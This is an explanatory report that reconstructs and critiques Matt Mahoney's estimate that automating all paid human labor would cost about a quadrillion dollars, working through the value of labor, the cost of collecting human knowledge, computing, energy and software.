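# Matt Mahoney's estimate of what it would cost to automate human labor

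## What the quadrillion dollars is meant to buy

Matt Mahoney is a computer scientist who has spent most of his career on data compression. In 2013 he estimated that building machines able to do all the work people now do for pay would cost one quadrillion US dollars (a thousand trillion, or 10^15). *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025) repeats the figure and attributes most of it to collecting what each person knows at the speed people speak or type. The figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, consistent with a true cost anywhere from about $100 trillion to $10 quadrillion.

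Mahoney earned his doctorate at Florida Tech in 2003, taught there until 2009, then did compression research at Ocarina Networks (which Dell bought in 2010) until 2015. He is now retired, according to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*. In 2000 he began PAQ, a series of open-source compressors that use neural networks to predict what comes next in a file. PAQ won a long-running contest, the Calgary compression challenge, in 2004. Two years later he set up the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which ranks programs by how small they can make a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize, which pays for better compression of Wikipedia text, grew out of the same effort. Jim Bowery suggested the text, and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter funded the prize.

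### Why a compression researcher counts in bits

Compressing text and predicting it are nearly the same problem. A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no choice. If a program gives a piece of text the probability *P*, the best code for that text takes log2(1/*P*) bits. Text with an even chance takes one bit, and text with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. A program that predicts English well gives high probabilities to what people really write, so it produces small files, and the size of those files measures how good its predictions are.

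In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney applies this idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. If the machine could compute the probability of every string that people might write, it could calculate the probability of each possible answer *a* to a question *q* as *P*(*qa*)/*P*(*q*). It could then choose answers with those probabilities and reply just as a person would, so the judge would have no way to tell the machine from the person.

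Mahoney notes that his argument covers only text. He leaves out vision and robotics, and he names swimming and recognizing a face as things nobody can learn from words. This limit matters more for an estimate of the cost of automating all human labor than for a benchmark, since many people earn their living with skills of that sort.

Mahoney also measures what one person knows in bits. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney uses a figure of about one. He estimates that a person reads, writes, hears and says about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which comes to a billion bits when well compressed. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reached the same number for long-term memory in 1986, from rates of learning and forgetting.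 These billion bits are the "1 Gb" per person in Mahoney's 2025 statement of the cost.

### The target

Mahoney's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has hardly changed since 2008, but his cost estimates have come to cover much more.

In April 2008 Mahoney wrote that the goal was to do the work people are paid for, not to duplicate the human brain. AGI needed to cost less than human labor, which he then put at $10,000 a year worldwide, rising by 3 to 4% a year. He got that growth rate by subtracting population growth from the growth of economic output (GDP). The $10,000 therefore looks like world output per person, which differs from a typical worker's wage because fewer than half of the world's people have jobs.

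Around 2018, in a summary of twenty years of research, Mahoney listed the quadrillion-dollar estimate as one of three hypotheses for which he had evidence but no proof. He added that the estimate was for several billion human-level intelligences, whereas most people who talk about AGI have a single one in mind. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but copying one mind several billion times would presumably not be enough, because the copies would all know the same things and an economy depends on people who know different things. Much of the cost depends on how much knowledge differs from person to person.

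Economists who write about AGI often have a similar target. *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, defines AGI as whatever makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work by computation. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* has a wider target, which is every task that any human can do, with a robot for the physical ones. Mahoney leaves out housework and raising one's own children because nobody pays for them. This makes his target narrower but measurable in money.

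Mahoney's estimate is based on the jobs of 2013, and by the time anyone had paid to automate them, people might be earning their living at something else. He observed in 2019 that total pay for work that machines couldn't do was still rising by 3 to 4% a year, part of a trend that had lasted centuries. Machines had been taking over work the whole time. Tractors and harvesters now do most of the work that occupied most people in 1800, and the pay moved to other jobs. *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar future, in which people write software that does more and more over fifty years and there is no particular day on which AGI arrives.

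### What the work is worth

In February 2019 Mahoney wrote that the world was paying people $87 trillion a year, about the whole of world GDP at the time, for work that machines were not smart enough to do.

A yearly sum and a one-off cost do not compare directly. The usual bridge is present value, which is what a future stream of income is worth today at a given rate of interest. At 5%, $2,000 in the bank pays $100 a year for ever, so a reliable promise of $100 a year for ever is worth $2,000 now. In general

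*V* = *Y* / *r*

where *Y* is the yearly income, *r* the interest rate and *V* the present value. Put in $87 trillion for *Y*. At 5% interest the answer is $1.74 quadrillion, and at 8.7% it is $1 quadrillion exactly. Without any interest, it takes 11.5 years of world output to add up to a quadrillion.

The $87 trillion and the quadrillion are both Mahoney's figures. This report reconstructs the division that connects them, including the interest rate, from his figures. The reconstruction can at least be made to fit 2013. Removing six years of growth from $87 trillion, at his own growth rate, gives a world output of roughly $70 trillion, and dividing that by 7% gives a quadrillion. A 7% rate is unremarkable and close to the long-run return on American shares.

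But a quadrillion dollars reached in this way is the *value* of automation, the most that someone who would collect all that income should pay for it. The quadrillion in Mahoney's 2025 essay is a *cost*, mostly that of getting knowledge out of people's heads. The two are easy to confuse because the figures are the same size, though the value and the cost need not be equal. If each figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten, their ratio could be off by a factor of a hundred, so the match doesn't help us decide whether the project would pay for itself.

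Mahoney's 2008 test shows what it would take to break even. A quadrillion dollars divided among 7 billion people is about $143,000 each. Borrowing that much at 7% costs $10,000 a year, which is what he assumed human labor cost at the time. At 5%, the interest falls to about $7,100 a year, and the machines are cheaper than human labor as long as running them costs less than the difference, about $2,900 a year per person.

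### GDP as a yardstick

The first problem with the $87 trillion is that it includes the part of GDP that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land, who would still want their money if nobody worked. The economist Anton Korinek said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that two-thirds of what an economy produces goes to labor and the remaining third to capital. On that split, workers earned about $58 trillion in 2019.

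The figure is also out of date. World GDP is now around $120 trillion in current dollars. The two corrections pull in opposite directions:

| Yearly amount | Present value at 5% | Present value at 8.7% | Interest rate that gives $1 quadrillion | Years to add up to $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP in 2019, $87 trillion | $1.74 quadrillion | $1.00 quadrillion | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Two-thirds of that, $58 trillion | $1.16 quadrillion | $0.67 quadrillion | 5.8% | 17.2 |
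| World GDP now, about $120 trillion | $2.40 quadrillion | $1.38 quadrillion | 12.0% | 8.3 |
| Two-thirds of that, $80 trillion | $1.60 quadrillion | $0.92 quadrillion | 8.0% | 12.5 |

The rule of thumb that workers receive two-thirds of GDP suits rich countries, and the worldwide share may well be lower. If it is one half, today's pay would be $60 trillion, worth $1.2 quadrillion at 5%. These differences matter little for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Confusing GDP with pay was a mistake in principle, but it changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

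Growth is a bigger problem for the estimate. The formula *V* = *Y*/*r* holds only if *Y* stays the same forever, and Mahoney has it rising by 3 to 4% a year. For an income that grows at a steady rate *g*, the formula becomes *V* = *Y*/(*r* − *g*). With $87 trillion, 5% interest and 3.5% growth, that gives $5.8 quadrillion, and the interest rate would have to be 12.2% to bring the value down to $1 quadrillion. Delay and running costs would both lower the value. If the machines took ten years to build, a constant $87 trillion a year at 5% interest would be worth $1.07 quadrillion today instead of $1.74 quadrillion, and every dollar spent on electricity and repairs comes off *Y*.

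All of this values the economy as it would be without the machines, so it leaves out their effect on output. Cunningham, in a 2026 draft, works through what happens to output if AGI is a perfect substitute for labor. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent machines, all in the United States, and has them double every year, so that the effective workforce roughly doubles too. Using the textbook production function in which labor's share is two-thirds, he puts the immediate gain in GDP at a third a year, but under that function doubling labor multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, a gain of 59%. Capital then grows as well, and before long output is nearly doubling each year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

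Even with slow adoption, the old GDP figure does not hold, at least on Cunningham's assumptions. Suppose actual output closes only 3.5% of its gap with potential output each year, which corresponds to a half-life of twenty years. After five years of doubling, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap adds more in a year than the whole original economy produced.

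Other estimates are far lower. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Cunningham discusses, experts expected rapid AI progress by 2030 to add about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth over 2025–2050, compared with slow progress. RAND, an American research institute, simulated one world in which AI can completely replace human workers and another in which it only assists them. Yearly growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the world where AI can replace workers (the median was 2.6), and RAND presents its results as an upper bound on the economic upside. Wachter considers the return investors need, and finds that productivity would have to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term for current spending on AI just to break even.

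It isn't obvious which of these to believe. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms humans at most tasks, which falls short of Mahoney's target, but RAND's scenario includes full replacement. Cunningham's result depends on machine labor having no bottleneck anywhere. He replies that a remaining bottleneck would mean AGI had not arrived yet. On Mahoney's definition, that seems right if the bottleneck is a person, but it could also be a mine or a power station.

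But even RAND's number leaves the valuation formula without a finite answer. Adding 3.8 points to the 3.5% growth that Mahoney started from makes *g* 7.3%, well above an interest rate of 5%. The economist Jessica Wachter describes the same problem in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, where she says that if booms of this size could go on for ever, "none of your present value formulas make any sense". Her model therefore allows for them over only two years.

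The interest rate *r* would probably rise along with *g*, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which lets lenders charge more. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia, a guest on the podcast Justified Posteriors, has studied whether real interest rates could for this reason serve as an early sign of transformative AI. A higher rate might keep the present value finite, but it would also make the rates of 5% and 8.7% poor guides to a world about to automate everything.

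A multiple of today's GDP also leaves out goods that don't exist yet, because they have no price today. Tamay Besiroglu is a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Slashdot reports that he expects full automation to bring goods and services that nobody can yet imagine. The economist Phil Trammell goes further, saying in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity".

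Automation would also change the price of existing work, which affects who might fund it. In *We Won't be Missed*, wages move toward the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. If several firms sell machines that can do a bookkeeper's work for $500 a year, none of them can charge the bookkeeper's old salary, and most of the gain goes to their customers. A company or government that spent a quadrillion dollars on automation therefore could not count on getting back $87 trillion a year, even if the world became much richer.

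## The cost of collecting what people know

Most of the quadrillion dollars would pay for the time people spend telling machines what they know. That part of the cost is

*C* = *N* × *b* × *u* × *w* / *s*

where *N* is the number of people, *b* the number of bits each person knows, *u* the share of those bits that the machines can't get from someone else or from written records, *w* the pay per second, and *s* the number of bits a person can convey in a second. Mahoney's values for people, bits, speed and pay come from separate writings between 2008 and 2025. The formula that combines them is a reconstruction.

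### A billion bits per person

Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research, based his 1986 figure on tests of what people remember. He reviewed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and were tested on the material later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a faint memory would show up in the score. He corrected for lucky guesses by comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the number of bits remembered by the time spent studying, and got about two bits a second for words, pictures and music. At that rate, sixteen hours a day for seventy years would add up to 2.9 billion bits. People forget a good part of that, which leaves roughly a billion.

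Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far higher. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, uses a range of 10 to 100 terabytes from the journalist Forrest Wickman. The upper figure assumes that the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections (synapses) each, and that each synapse stores one byte. Wickman warns that one byte may be too much or too little. AI Impacts' higher synapse count would give 180 to 320 terabytes by the same method, but the project keeps Wickman's range because it is the common view among neuroscientists.

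Even ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits, or 80,000 times Landauer's figure. A person learning two bits a second would need more than a million years to learn that much.

Mahoney noticed the gap in April 2008, when he put the brain at 10^15 synapses with one bit each. His explanation was that neurons are slow, so the brain has to work in parallel, with many copies of the same part. Early in the visual system, for example, huge numbers of nearly identical cells each detect spots in their own patch of the view. A computer can store one spot filter and apply it across the whole picture. The number of synapses may therefore matter for the size of the computer, but the copies don't add to the knowledge that has to be collected from people. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle also objects to counting synapses in his essay *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, because the brain is highly redundant and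 the existence of a synapse doesn't prove that it adds to memory.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, though it has 100 trillion synapses. That limit is a hundred times Landauer's estimate, and if the true amount were close to it, collecting the information would cost about a hundred times as much. Some of the difference would presumably be skills like balance, which people can't put into words.

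Mahoney's "1 Gb" can be read as a gigabit, which matches Landauer's figure, or as the gigabyte of text that Mahoney allows for a lifetime's language. The two readings are consistent because a gigabyte of text is eight billion bits uncompressed and compresses to about one billion. Reading "1 Gb" as eight billion bits of compressed knowledge would make the cost estimate eight times too high.

A lifetime's gigabyte of language and Landauer's billion bits match less closely than they seem to, because they measure different things. Someone reading at 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits a second and, on Landauer's figures, remembers about two of them. Most of the gigabyte is therefore never remembered, while Landauer's billion bits also include pictures and tunes. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, equates its gigabyte of Wikipedia with the non-visual knowledge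 of an average adult, which is a third quantity. The match is probably close enough for an estimate that only has to be right to within a factor of ten.

### How fast people can pass it on

In 2019 Mahoney estimated that knowledge can be collected from each person at no more than about 150 words per minute. An English word and the space after it come to about six characters, at about one bit per character, so this rate is about 15 bits per second. Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog AI project, replied that software would be able to read the web instead.

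Mahoney had earlier given a similar figure, estimating that transcribing speech and compressing the text would take about 20 bits a second, compared with about 8,000 for a recording of reasonable quality. Nearly all of the 8,000 bits describe the sound of the voice.

Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured speech in 17 languages and found a higher rate, about 39 bits a second. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain holds speech sounds in memory, gives a range of 35 to 40. People average around six syllables a second, and each syllable carries less information in languages that are spoken faster.

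Part of the gap between 15 and 39 bits a second comes from speaking speed. At about one and a half syllables per English word, 150 words a minute is less than four syllables a second, which is slower than the speech in the study by Coupé and colleagues. The rest comes from how they count bits. They measure how surprising a syllable is given only the syllable before it in the word, whereas Mahoney's one bit per character assumes a reader who predicts from everything that came earlier. A gigabyte of text would also hold more than a billion bits by their count, so dividing Mahoney's billion bits by 39 underestimates the cost of collection. Using their faster speech but keeping six bits a word gives about 24 bits a second.

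Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a lower number in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which surveys typing, movement, perception and memory. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, reports their result as typically about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister count only the information that changes the outcome of a task. For a typist, that includes which key comes next but not small differences in how the finger lands.

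A brain implant might not raise this limit by much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink implant with a very large number of channels might eventually be about as fast as a phone call. The bottleneck would then be deciding what to say, and more electrodes wouldn't help much with that. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* also points out that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, so they can't settle what an implant could do.

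### The sum

Mahoney's $10,000 a year, spread over 2,000 working hours, is $5 an hour. At 15 bits a second, a billion bits take about 18,500 hours to convey, a little over nine years of full-time work. That costs about $93,000 a person. For 7 billion people it comes to about $650 trillion, on the assumption that no two of them know any of the same things. The other rates give:

| Bits per second | Hours per person | Pay per person | Total, no overlap | Total, 90% overlap | Total, 99% overlap |
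|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Zheng and Meister) | 27,800 | $139,000 | $970 trillion | $97 trillion | $9.7 trillion |
| 15 (Mahoney, 150 words a minute) | 18,500 | $93,000 | $650 trillion | $65 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| 20 (Mahoney, compressed speech) | 13,900 | $69,000 | $490 trillion | $49 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| 39 (Coupé and colleagues) | 7,100 | $36,000 | $250 trillion | $25 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

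The choice of $5 matters fairly little. Mahoney's wage is roughly world output per person, so the $650 trillion is a little over nine years of world output at the time. If output per person doubles, the cost doubles, but so does the value of the work the machines would take over. At today's output of about $120 trillion a year, the same number of years would cost $1.1 quadrillion.

The figure of seven billion people is a cruder simplification, since it includes babies and everyone else without a job. Interviewing only people in paid work would cut the hours by more than half, though each hour would cost more because the average worker earns more than the average person. The estimate also assumes that the listener is a machine and costs nothing. Paying human interviewers at the same rate would double the total.

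### Overlap

The highest and lowest rates in the table differ by a factor of four, but overlap in what people know can easily change the cost estimate by a factor of a hundred and is much harder to measure.

The quantity *u* also needs a careful definition. Suppose that exactly ten people know each fact. Then other people know everything that any one person knows, but somebody still has to supply each fact once, so *u* is one tenth, not zero. If nothing is written down, 90% overlap means that ten people on average share each piece of knowledge, and 99% means that a hundred do.

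Mahoney gives no figure for overlap in his 2025 statement of the cost, but he says that collecting knowledge accounts for most of the quadrillion dollars, so it should come to at least $500 trillion. At 15 bits a second and $5 an hour, reaching that amount requires an overlap below about 23%. At 10 bits a second the overlap could be as high as 49%, and at 39 bits a second the cost falls short of $500 trillion even with no overlap. Mahoney may still have assumed high overlap in 2013 if he used other values for pay or speed, but they would have to be very different. With 99% overlap and 15 bits a second, reaching $500 trillion would take pay of about $390 an hour.

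An overlap as low as 23% is hard to believe. People who speak the same language share its words and grammar, and people who went to school learned mostly the same things there. Two bus drivers in different cities both know how to drive a bus, what the road signs mean and what to do when a passenger falls ill, but they know different routes, regular passengers and junctions where cars cut in. Mahoney's own gigabyte of language also suggests a higher overlap, because everything a person hears or reads came from somebody else, so at least one other person knew it at some point.

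Much of the knowledge people don't share, such as their cousins' faces or the events of an old holiday, has little to do with work. If machines need only the knowledge used at work, *u* could be well under 1%. But the unshared facts that do matter at work may be the most expensive to collect, because they change. The bus driver would have to report again every time the route changed.

Overlap saves money only if people can skip the parts that the machines already have. Suppose 99% of what a woman knows about her job is common knowledge, but she can't tell which 1% isn't, so she has to talk through all of it. She still needs 18,500 hours, and the cost is the same as if there were no overlap. Mahoney made a related point on a mailing list in July 2011. He wrote that a computer can compress many similar messages to save space, but people still have to process them at full length. Reaching the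 $6.5 trillion figure therefore requires a way to choose questions that cover only what the machines don't already have.

Compression offers a way to measure how much two people's knowledge overlaps. If everything each person knows were written out as text, the two texts could be compressed separately and then together. If each comes to a billion bits alone and the pair comes to 1.1 billion, the second person has added only 100 million bits, and the overlap is 90%. Information theorists call the 900 million bits saved the mutual information between the two texts. Doing this for everything a person knows is impractical, but one could try it on samples, such as long interviews with people in the same trade. The compressor would have to be very good, because a weak one would miss the overlap whenever two people said the same thing in different words.

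### The network that was to collect it

To collect what people know, Mahoney proposed in 2008 a worldwide network of specialist programs, each good at one narrow subject, that would pass questions and answers to each other and to people. The proposal grew out of his 1998 master's thesis, in which he simulated a distributed index (one spread over many computers with no central copy) to show that it could grow large and survive failures.

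Mahoney wrote in the 2011 messages that it would look to a user like an email program without a "to" box. The user types a message in ordinary language, and it goes into a public pool, where it reaches the people and machines it is relevant to. In return, the user gets messages from the pool, ranked by their estimated relevance based on the user's earlier posts.

Mahoney's proposal relies on a set of rules for passing messages, which he called competitive message routing (CMR). Each computer on the network, a *peer*, can produce, receive or pass on messages. The sender signs and dates every message so that others can check who wrote it. If each peer simply sent two copies of a message to other peers at random, the message would reach 7 billion peers after about 33 doublings. In a large network this would overload every peer, so peers learn to send messages more selectively. They keep the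 messages their neighbours have sent and compare new ones with them to find out which peers specialise in which subjects. A question about boilers then goes to peers that have handled boilers before.

The comparison again requires estimating the mutual information between messages, which Mahoney called an AI problem and left to the market to solve. The same calculation could identify what is already known, so that people can skip it. If a program can answer the boiler question, no heating engineer has to spend time on it. People would need to answer only the questions that no machine could, and each answer would add something new to the network.

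People would take part because they would gain attention and then money. Mahoney assumed that the network would be hostile, with peers trying to push their own messages, and that information has negative value to people on average because it takes time to read. Peers would therefore favour messages from those who had a reputation for being useful or whom a trusted peer vouched for. A peer with a good reputation could sell higher rankings to others as advertising. Another member of the list objected that this still seemed to favour big players. Mahoney answered that anyone could join, just as anyone could start a website or a blog. He accepted that large companies would keep the advantage of their reputations but thought they would lose that of holding more content than anyone else.

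Mahoney expected the software to be a tiny part of the cost. He compared writing it to creating the first versions of HTTP and HTML, the web's basic standards, which he said took one person six weeks. He compared supplying the knowledge and computers to building the web itself.

Under this plan, no single buyer has to pay $650 trillion. The work takes the same number of hours, but millions of advertisers and users pay for them, or people contribute them for free because they like being read. Advertising probably could not cover the full cost. It brings in roughly a trillion dollars a year worldwide, so raising $650 trillion would take 650 years even if all of that revenue went to people supplying knowledge. At 99% overlap, it would take six and a half years, provided that the network actually collects only the knowledge it lacks.

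## The cost of the computers and the programs

Besides knowledge, Mahoney named two components of AGI, hardware and software. Since Mahoney attributes most of the quadrillion dollars to knowledge, the other two together should cost less than $500 trillion. Software would cost far less than that. The cost of hardware is much less certain, because nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand how much computing a person's work takes.

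### How much computing a person's work takes

Mahoney also used his April 2008 figure of 10^15 one-bit synapses to estimate computing speed. He allowed a tenth of a second for the brain to respond, so each synapse acts ten times a second, for a total of 10^16 operations a second. He thought a machine could manage with far less, and guessed from his compression work that modeling language would take about 10^13. If he was right, and computing costs kept halving every 18 months to two years, AGI was at least 10 to 15 years away. If there was no shortcut to simulating the brain, it was 30 years away. The difference between the two dates is the 15 to 20 years that costs would take to halve ten times, which would offset the thousandfold increase in computing.

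Steve Richfield, another member of the mailing list, doubted the synapse count. Laboratory workers had told him that a researcher has to look at about 200 synapses to find one that does anything. They didn't publish the number because they had no practical way to prove it. Richfield also thought one bit per synapse was too little, because synapses appear to do fairly precise analog computation and a machine would have to store the wiring too.

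Hearsay like this is weak evidence, but his two objections largely cancel out anyway. If one synapse in 200 works, 5 trillion are left. Each needs 37 bits to identify one neuron among 10^11 and another 16 bits to record the strength of the connection. The total is about 2.7×10^14 bits, roughly a quarter of Mahoney's figure.

Two months later Mahoney sketched a machine that divided the brain among a million processors, each simulating a cubic millimeter with 1.25 gigabytes of memory. Ed Porter answered that each connection needed at least two bytes, which raises the memory to 20 gigabytes per processor, and he wasn't sure the processors could handle all their connections in time. The price is a bigger obstacle. A quadrillion dollars comes to $143,000 per person, or 14 cents for each of the million processors.

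Mahoney didn't think anyone should build AGI this way. *The Jaguar Supercomputer* (Mahoney, 2009) gives further reasons why the brain has so many more synapses than Landauer's billion bits would need. Some may be backups for synapses that fail. Others may be needed because neurons send on-off signals, so a smooth movement takes thousands of neurons, each controlling one muscle fiber. Mahoney admitted he couldn't explain the whole gap.

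By about 2018, Mahoney had raised his estimate of the computing power needed for language to 1.5×10^15 operations a second, 150 times his 2008 guess. He assumed that language takes up a tenth of the brain, which gave him 10^14 operations per character, at 150 words a minute. The compression programs he had tested used at most a million operations per byte, so neither estimate is based on tests at anything near that scale.

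*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is probably the most thorough attempt at the question. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, such as adding up what the brain's mechanisms do, or scaling up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate. He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second is enough, and more likely than not that 10^15 is. An operation here is one addition or multiplication by a computer chip. His numbers assume the right software and plenty of memory. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for an upper bound of 10^14 operations a second, about what one gaming graphics card can do.

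### Energy

In 2019 Mahoney wrote that a brain performs 10^25 operations in a lifetime, using 10^-15 joule for each. He said this was a million times more efficient than transistors could be. Over 80 years, or 2.5 billion seconds, a brain would perform about 4×10^15 operations a second and use 4 watts, though real brains use about 20. A computer a million times less efficient would need 4 megawatts. Its electricity would cost $3.5 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, to replace a worker who earns $10,000. Mahoney concluded that AGI would require computing by moving atoms instead of electrons.

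The energy gap is now far smaller than a factor of a million. Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used for AI, does about 2.25×10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. It therefore uses about 4.4×10^-13 joule per operation, 440 times Mahoney's figure for the brain. Two of these chips could do 4×10^15 operations a second, using about 1.8 kilowatts.

Mahoney's millionfold energy gap was too large even in 2019 for chips designed for AI. Carlsmith cites Nvidia's V100, which did about 10^14 operations a second and cost about $10,000. It drew 300 watts, which makes the gap about 3,000-fold. A millionfold gap would mean a billionth of a joule per operation, which is closer to what an ordinary desktop processor uses. The newer chip needs about a seventh of the V100's energy per operation, so Mahoney's remark that Moore's law was dead also looks too strong. MIT FutureTech's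 *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* counts more efficient hardware among the main advantages that today's AI developers have over earlier ones.

A LessWrong post, *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, finds a similar gap using a different method. It estimates that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per agent, which it calls 100 times less efficient than the brain.

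However, all these ratios compare different things. A chip operation is arithmetic on two numbers, while a synaptic event is a signal crossing from one cell to another, and nobody knows how many chip operations it takes to replace one synaptic event. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle describes synapse operations as quite low-level and the brain's analog additions as more powerful, and therefore fewer. If it takes 100 chip operations to replace one synaptic event, the gap is 44,000 instead of 440. If one chip operation can replace ten synaptic events, the gap is 44. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking how much computing would be enough to do the same tasks, which is a better question for a cost estimate and doesn't assume that the brain does anything like arithmetic.

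### Seven billion machines

The table shows each estimate multiplied by 7 billion people, using the B200's speed and power consumption and a price of $35,000 per chip. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 terawatts.

| Operations a second per person | Cost of chips | Power | Compared with world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Carlsmith, low end) | $1.1 trillion | 0.03 terawatts | 1% |
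| 10^14 (Byrnes) | $11 trillion | 0.3 terawatts | 9% |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, probably enough) | $110 trillion | 3.1 terawatts | 90% |
| 4×10^15 (Mahoney, 2019) | $440 trillion | 12 terawatts | 3.5 times |
| 10^16 (Mahoney, 2008) | $1.1 quadrillion | 31 terawatts | 9 times |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high end) | $11 quadrillion | 310 terawatts | 90 times |

Seven billion machines would use less than 1% of the world's electricity at 4 watts each, but 8,000 times the world's supply at 4 megawatts each, or about a sixth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If this millionfold gap were real, the power needed would rule out the project regardless of what the knowledge cost.

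The work requires fewer than seven billion machines. Fewer than half of all people have jobs, and a full-time worker works about 2,000 of the year's 8,766 hours, while a machine can run day and night. If the work can be spread evenly around the clock, about a ninth of the hardware is enough. This lowers Mahoney's 2019 figure to $50 trillion of chips and 1.4 terawatts. But AI chips in real use often run at half their listed speed or less, and the buildings, networks and cooling can cost as much as the chips. Doubling the cost for each of these gives about $200 trillion using Mahoney's figure and $50 trillion using Carlsmith's 10^15.

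The computers and the programs would each cost well below the $650 trillion for collecting knowledge with no overlap. With 90% overlap, collecting knowledge would cost $65 trillion, and the computers would become the most expensive part if Mahoney's own figure for the brain is used. Hardware also wears out, and replacing $200 trillion of it every five years would cost $40 trillion a year, about half of what the world now pays its workers.

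Memory could raise the cost much further. At one bit each, 10^15 synapses take up 125 terabytes. A B200 has about 192 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one brain takes some 650 chips, though two are enough for the arithmetic. The LessWrong post avoids this by having all 1,000 agents share one network. An economy of specialists needs networks that differ, but only the differences need separate storage. If Landauer is right, everything a person knows fits in 125 megabytes. For 7 billion people that comes to 875,000 terabytes. At $20 a terabyte, the disks would cost about $18 million, while collecting the knowledge could cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

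Prices were much higher when Mahoney made his estimate. An older page, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, gives $3 for every billion operations a second, nearly 200 times the B200's price. At that price, hardware for 10^16 operations a second costs $30 million per person, or $210 quadrillion for 7 billion people. Even if the machines were shared around the clock, the total would be more than $20 quadrillion. Mahoney's estimate of $1 quadrillion, spent mostly on knowledge, therefore makes sense only if he expected computers to become far cheaper or the machines to need far less computing than a brain.

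### The programs

Mahoney estimated the size of the software from human DNA, which holds about 6×10^9 bits. He equated this with 300 million lines of code, at 20 bits a line. He wrote that programmers had produced 10 lines a day since 1950. At that rate, 300 million lines would take 30 million working days, or 120,000 programmer-years at 250 days a year. At $100,000 a year, the code would cost $12 billion, or $40 a line. The total is about a thousandth of one percent of a quadrillion dollars.

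The DNA comparison is rough, and 300 million lines may be far too many, because only one or two percent of human DNA codes for proteins and much of the rest is repetitive. Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, quotes the game programmer John Carmack, who expected AGI to take tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. At 10 lines a day, 50,000 lines would take that person 20 years and cost $2 million. Mahoney's estimate is 6,000 times as many lines, but using the smaller number would not change the total.

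Mahoney's figure of 10 lines of code a day no longer holds, at least by volume. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in an October 2026 filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But as Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the company doesn't specify what it counts as a contribution. If the same factor applied to Mahoney's 10 lines, the job would shrink to about 2,700 programmer-years and $270 million, plus the cost of running the AI.

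Code can be even cheaper when AI writes it with almost no human supervision. The blog post *AI - Taking Your Job or Your Pension Money?* quotes an account of 16 AI agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a chip can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and cost $20,000, or 20 cents a line. At that price, 300 million lines would cost $60 million. A compiler is a favorable case, though, because developers can check its output against that of existing compilers.

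For most programs, someone has to check whether the code is right. *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, by a working programmer, argues that a line of code is now worth almost nothing until it has been reviewed, when it is worth as much as ever. Mahoney's figure of 10 lines a day presumably counted finished lines, including the time for design and testing. If review remains as slow as before, the cost stays near $12 billion.

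Lines of code also don't measure training, the repeated adjustment of a modern AI system's internal numbers on examples, through which it acquires most of what it needs. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train. Training is a hardware cost, and developers pay it once for each model, however many copies they run. Mahoney's lifetime total of 10^25 operations would take one B200 about 140 years. Spread over many chips, the same work would cost around $1.1 million, including electricity and assuming each chip lasts five years. Training a thousand different specialists that way would cost about a billion dollars.

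### What companies are spending

*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, a Fortune article from October 2026, puts the year's planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These figures add up to $740 billion, or 0.07% of a quadrillion dollars. Spending a quadrillion dollars at that rate would take about 1,350 years.

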